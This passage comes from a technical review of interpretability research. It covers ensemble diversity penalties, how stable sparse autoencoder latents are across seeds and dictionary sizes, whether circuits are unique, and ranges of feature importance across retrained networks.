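On images that joined a digit and a vehicle, the first networks relied entirely on the digits, like those of Shah and colleagues, so swapping the vehicles between the classes had no effect. In later rounds, the networks misclassified more than 70% of images when the vehicles were swapped. The method had made them use the vehicles, but their error on ordinary test images also rose because vehicles are harder to recognise.

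The features that the networks represented changed much less than the features they used. A linear decoder could distinguish cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy from the activations of early networks and 69.3% (standard deviation 3.9 points) from those of later ones. The method seems to work largely by blocking the digits until the network has to rely on something else.

It did not help much with larger image classifiers. Yunis trained ensembles on small ImageNet pictures and fitted a linear classifier to their joined activations for CIFAR-100:

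| Source of the activations | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ensemble with different seeds | 29.8% |
| Ensemble from the spectral method | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

The networks in the spectral ensemble had activations about as similar to one another as those of networks that differed only in their seeds. Yunis suspects the networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form. The forum post *Different way classifiers can be diverse* describes this danger with photographs of lions and huskies, which two networks could both still classify by colour even if they were forced to have different weights.

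The similarity penalty in the last row acts on the activations instead. Each new network minimises its usual loss plus a multiple of its CKA similarity to a randomly chosen earlier network. The penalty used no information about CIFAR-100, yet it improved the result by almost six points over different seeds, which shows that reseeding had left useful features unlearned.

The same penalty did not clearly help in language modelling. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Ensembles with different seeds had a loss of 7.68 on this unfamiliar text, better than a single wider model. He then tried twelve ways to make the members more diverse, including several forms of the similarity penalty, rewards for different predictions, and extra weight on tokens that earlier models had predicted badly. These ensembles had losses from 7.65 to 7.72, with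 standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05, so none was clearly better than changing the seed.

Yunis found a likely reason why the similarity penalty failed. The penalty made the language models' activations less similar, but the gradients of their prediction loss remained as similar as before. The models had satisfied the penalty without much change in how they predicted text. In the image classifiers, the penalty made both activations and gradients less similar. Methods that compare predictions have a different problem, because they cannot distinguish an unusual correct prediction from an unusual mistake.

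These results provide little evidence about large language models. If the loss of 7.68 is in nats, the usual unit, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,200. When models predict the test text this badly, their results may not show whether they have learned additional features that would help a better model.

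## Whether one network has a single correct list of features

Yunis could measure whether his networks had become more alike, but a similarity score does not show which features changed. That requires a list of the features in each network. If two networks trained with different seeds yield different lists, the networks may differ, or the method may produce a different list every time, even on the same frozen network. To find out which, a researcher has to rerun the method on a single frozen network and measure how much the list varies.

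### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. For a vector of activations h, taken from one layer as the model reads one token, it computes

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The list z is many times longer than h, and the function σ sets almost all of z's entries to zero. In the common TopK design, σ keeps only the k largest entries, for example 64 out of 16,384. Each entry is a latent with its own direction, a column of W_dec, so ĥ is a weighted sum of k directions plus a constant. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². An older design has no fixed k and adds an L1 penalty on the total size of the entries.

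Researchers interpret a latent by collecting the texts that activate it and usually having a language model describe what those texts have in common. The description names a feature, such as "adverbs that express frequency". The training objective does not depend on what the model later does with h, so a latent is at best evidence that the model represents a feature, not that the model uses it.

### The same network with another seed

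Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only their initial weights. Like neurons, latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them across SAEs. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (an angle below about 46°). Such a match would rarely occur by chance, since in 768 dimensions the best of 32,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with a given direction.

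Two other studies used the same threshold. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained a tiny dictionary on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

| Study and model | Latents in the dictionary | Shared between two seeds |
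|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues, reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia with 160 million parameters | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

As dictionaries grow, the percentage of latents shared between seeds falls, but the number of shared latents rises. In the embedding models, it rises from about 470 to 3,560 and then to 17,900. Peng and colleagues also raised k from 32 to 64 for the largest of their three dictionaries, so width is not the only cause of the falling percentage. Paulo and Belrose found that a larger k reduces the overlap at constant width, while longer training increases it.

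Some of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

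### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75, so two of these dictionaries share roughly three quarters of their latents. This is much more than Paulo and Belrose found, but the model and layer were different, and the test was looser because it compared only decoder directions.

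Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They report that 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% unstable in one comparison, and 44.7% and 8.0% in another with the same settings. When they trained on up to ten billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

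A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar phrases. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents.

Unstable latents also have less effect on the model's predictions. The researchers removed some latents from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing stable latents did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. This difference in number more than made up for stable latents being active about 2.4 times as often. The result is good evidence that a typical unstable latent has little effect on average. It could still matter for the few texts that activate it, and removing individual latents does not test what would happen without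 the whole region of activation space that they occupy.

That region seems to recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also captured another SAE's unstable latents well. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the unstable latents effectively occupy 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture about 65% of the squared length of any set of vectors.

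### One plane, many dictionaries

A two-dimensional example shows how a region can recur when its latents do not. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane and can point in any direction. Dictionary P has three latents, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Dictionary Q also has three, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Latents cannot be negative, and each dictionary may use two at a time. These are their descriptions of three activations of length 1:

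| Activation points to | Dictionary P | Dictionary Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 at 0° | 1.00 at 60°, 1.00 at 300° |
| 60° | 1.00 at 0°, 1.00 at 120° | 1.00 at 60° |
| 90° | 0.58 at 0°, 1.15 at 120° | 1.15 at 60°, 0.58 at 180° |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. The closest latents in P and Q are 60° apart (cosine 0.5), so no latents would match at a threshold of 0.7. If activations point in all directions equally often, the data give no reason to prefer either dictionary, or any other rotation of the three latents.

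The choice of dictionary also affects the results of interventions. Removing the strongest latent from an activation at 90° leaves a remainder that points to 0° with dictionary P and to 180° with dictionary Q. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether removing a latent has the same effect on the model's output as removing its match from another seed. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

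The tie between dictionaries P and Q can break if activations point only to 0°, 120° or 240°, because P then needs one latent for each activation and Q needs two. If k is 2, both still have zero error. If k is 1, P still has none, but Q loses three quarters of the squared length. An L1 penalty would also favour P, because P's entries add up to 1 and Q's to 2. This may partly explain why stricter sparsity makes SAEs more stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues reduced k from 80 to 32, the unstable share fell from 11.8% to 5.3%. With an L1 penalty it was below 1%, but those SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

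Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in GPT-2.

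### Dictionaries of different sizes

The list of features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued from this that latents are not basic units. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues used a second SAE to break latents down into more specific ones, and a latent in a small dictionary could be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

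Peng and colleagues defend the opposite view, that language models have "atomic" features. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, called a dictionary. They prove that this dictionary is unique if all combinations of K directions occur with sufficiently varied strengths and the directions are different enough from one another. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of M directions can describe every activation with at most K at a time, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K directions for some activations.

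The theorem requires any 2K directions to be linearly independent, which rules out the plane in the example above, because three directions in a plane never are. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results on GPT-2, where most latents might meet the condition and some might not.

A second theorem predicts that a dictionary that is too small will still recover the most common atomic features. In the experiments, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072. If larger dictionaries always replaced broad latents with narrow ones, this share should have been much lower. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

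Some broad latents disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to nearly all tested words beginning with "a". A dictionary of 2,048 had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each a mixture of the general "a" direction and a more specific one. With 131,072, a latent for "a" appeared again alongside the specific ones. This no longer happened when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at a time, so overly strict sparsity may explain some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues observed.

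This seriously challenges the view that latents are arbitrary, but the guarantee covers only the most common features, and nearly half of the dictionary's 32,768 latents changed with the seed. It is unknown whether the same persistence holds for activations inside a model that generates text.

### Plausible latents in untrained networks

A clear description does not show that a latent corresponds to something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each latent, then used the description to predict where it would be active. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. However, the latents of random networks were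 mostly active on only one or a few tokens, while those of trained networks were active on more varied tokens in later layers.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored highly. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a latent reflects something the network learned.

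Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, offers an account of how chance could determine what each latent becomes. The theory concerns a simpler model in which several cluster centres all start at the average of the data. This arrangement becomes unstable when the clusters' precision (how narrow they are) exceeds

β_c = 1 / λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the data along their main direction. All the centres can then move away along the same few directions, and small random differences determine which way each one goes. For SAEs this is an analogy, not a proof.

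Yang tested this with SAEs of 2,048 latents on a Pythia model, measuring each latent's purity as the share of its 100 strongest tokens that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. The 10% of latents with the highest purity after 5% of training had an average purity of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the lowest 10% and 0.22 by chance. Across all latents, the rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41, so final purity was far from settled at that point. Yang followed latents within each run and did not check whether the same ones appeared with other seeds. The results fit the idea that latents are drawn at random from a common subspace, but they do not show that low-purity latents are the unstable ones.

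### Circuits are not unique either

Instead of listing features, researchers can look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour. If the network has redundant parts, more than one circuit can fit this definition. Suppose a network has ten neurons, any one of which is enough to trigger the right answer on every test input. Any non-empty subset of them reproduces the behaviour, which gives 1,023 circuits. Ten of these contain only one neuron, so there is no single smallest circuit either.

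In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of one network, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

In a large model, the circuit also depends on the examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, keep the most important 5% of the connections between a model's components and replace the signals on all the others with those from a different prompt. They then calculate

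faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Researchers created variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants in the same model. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For example, one task tested Qwen2.5-7B on which object was in which box. The circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

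One network can process different inputs in different ways, so finding a different circuit for each variant does not mean that the explanations conflict. More troubling, high faithfulness can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuits for the separate tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so it probably combined two mechanisms.

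The number of circuits also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand. For each type, he ranked the connections in the Gemma-2-2B model by importance. When he grouped types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, he found about five families of circuits. With a threshold of 0.4 he found only one family, and with a threshold close to 1 each type formed its own family.

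### From unstable latents to no canonical features

These findings have led some researchers to doubt that networks have canonical features at all. The argument goes as follows:

1. SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds contain different latents.
2. These SAEs describe the network equally well.
3. If the network had a canonical list of features, equally good descriptions would agree on it.
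4. Therefore, the network has no canonical list.

It is well established that some latents differ. But the share that differ ranges from 7% to 70% in the table above, and these latents tend to be rare and to have little effect. At most, this premise gives reason to doubt part of the list.

SAEs trained with different seeds usually reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the second premise is plausible for ordinary runs, but it does not hold for every selection of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds and built new SAEs from them. After brief further training, the SAEs built from the most reproducible latents reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, while those built from the least reproducible latents did much worse. This is some evidence that reproducible latents are a better description.

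The third premise is the weakest. The artificial data was built from 100 features, so a correct list existed, yet the SAEs disagreed about 20 of them. Disagreement between SAEs can therefore come from the method. Peng and colleagues' theorem also shows that a unique list can exist in principle, though no one has shown that real models meet its conditions exactly.

If activations fill a plane evenly, nothing about the activations alone favours P over Q. Asking for the correct directions can still make sense, because later layers may respond to one direction in the plane and ignore the rest. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations would miss this. If the later layers treat all directions in the plane alike, the plane itself is the natural unit, and it recurs across seeds. The argument therefore refutes the claim that one SAE provides the canonical list, but such a list may still exist,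 and it might include planes and larger subspaces as well as single directions.

### What one network reveals about its retrained siblings

Even a perfect list of one network's features might not apply to another network, since networks trained on modular addition can learn different frequencies. Conversely, two SAEs could give different lists for two identical networks.

A comparison of retrained networks therefore needs a baseline, which is the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same network. Suppose SAEs on two different networks share 40% of their latents. A baseline of 42% would give little sign that the networks differ, while a baseline of 90% would indicate a large difference. Peng and colleagues matched about 11,000 of 131,072 latents between two embedding models by how similarly they responded to texts. Differences between the models cannot explain all of the mismatch, since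 two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 54.5% of their directions, in a dictionary a quarter of the size.

*PhysSAE* (2026) includes such a baseline. It studies networks that solve physics equations and trains three SAEs on each retrained network. SAEs on the same network had little in common, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents. But a coarser property, a summary measure of how localised the causal effects were, remained stable even when the networks themselves were retrained.

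The number of networks studied limits how far a finding generalises. Suppose a property occurs in a share q of all training runs. The probability of finding it in all of n networks is qⁿ. If we rule out values of q that would make this probability less than 5%, then

q ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

A property seen in the only network tested might occur in as few as 5% of runs, at 95% confidence. This lower limit rises to 55% if five out of five networks have the property, and to 97% if 100 out of 100 do. The limit applies only to runs that differ in the same ways as those tested, so it doesn't cover a new architecture or data set.

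Whether a claim about one network holds for others also depends on how specific the claim is. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks add by combining positions on circles, but only one uses frequency 14. Similarly, an explanation of why the BERT models fail on passive sentences could apply to all 100, but an explanation of how the best one handles swapped subjects and objects could not.

### Several seeds, subspaces and ranges

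The simplest remedy is to train several SAEs and report how often each latent recurs. The pooled SAEs go further by keeping mostly the latents that recur. On a set of standard tests, they scored slightly better than an ordinary SAE on two measures, including how well their latents could be described, and slightly worse on two others. Pooling risks discarding real but rare features that most runs miss.

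Where latents are unstable, a researcher can report the subspace they share and intervene on all of it. The result then doesn't depend on which directions one SAE happened to learn. But a subspace of several hundred dimensions is much harder to describe than a single latent.

For variation between networks, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed a range in place of a single measure of importance, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They measure how much a model relies on a variable by how much its error grows when an experimenter shuffles that variable's values among the examples. They then find the lowest and highest reliance among all models whose accuracy is close to the best. With the matching cues A and B from the first section, and equal numbers of both labels, shuffling raises the error by these percentage points:

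| Rule | Shuffle A | Shuffle B | Shuffle A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer A" | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| "Answer B" | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "1 if both" | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| "1 if either" | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The importance of A ranges from 0 to 50 across the rules, so the data do not determine whether a good model needs it. The importance of the pair is 50 for every rule, so the group is well determined even though its members are not, as with the latents in a plane.

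Nobody can search all the deep networks that perform well on a task, and retraining with new seeds finds only those that ordinary training tends to reach. Networks can fit Scimeca and colleagues' training images of coloured shapes perfectly by using shape, but all the fully connected networks they trained relied on colour. Looking only at those networks would suggest that shape has no importance. Training networks to disagree with each other could reveal more of the range of a feature's importance across good models, but the true range may still be wider.
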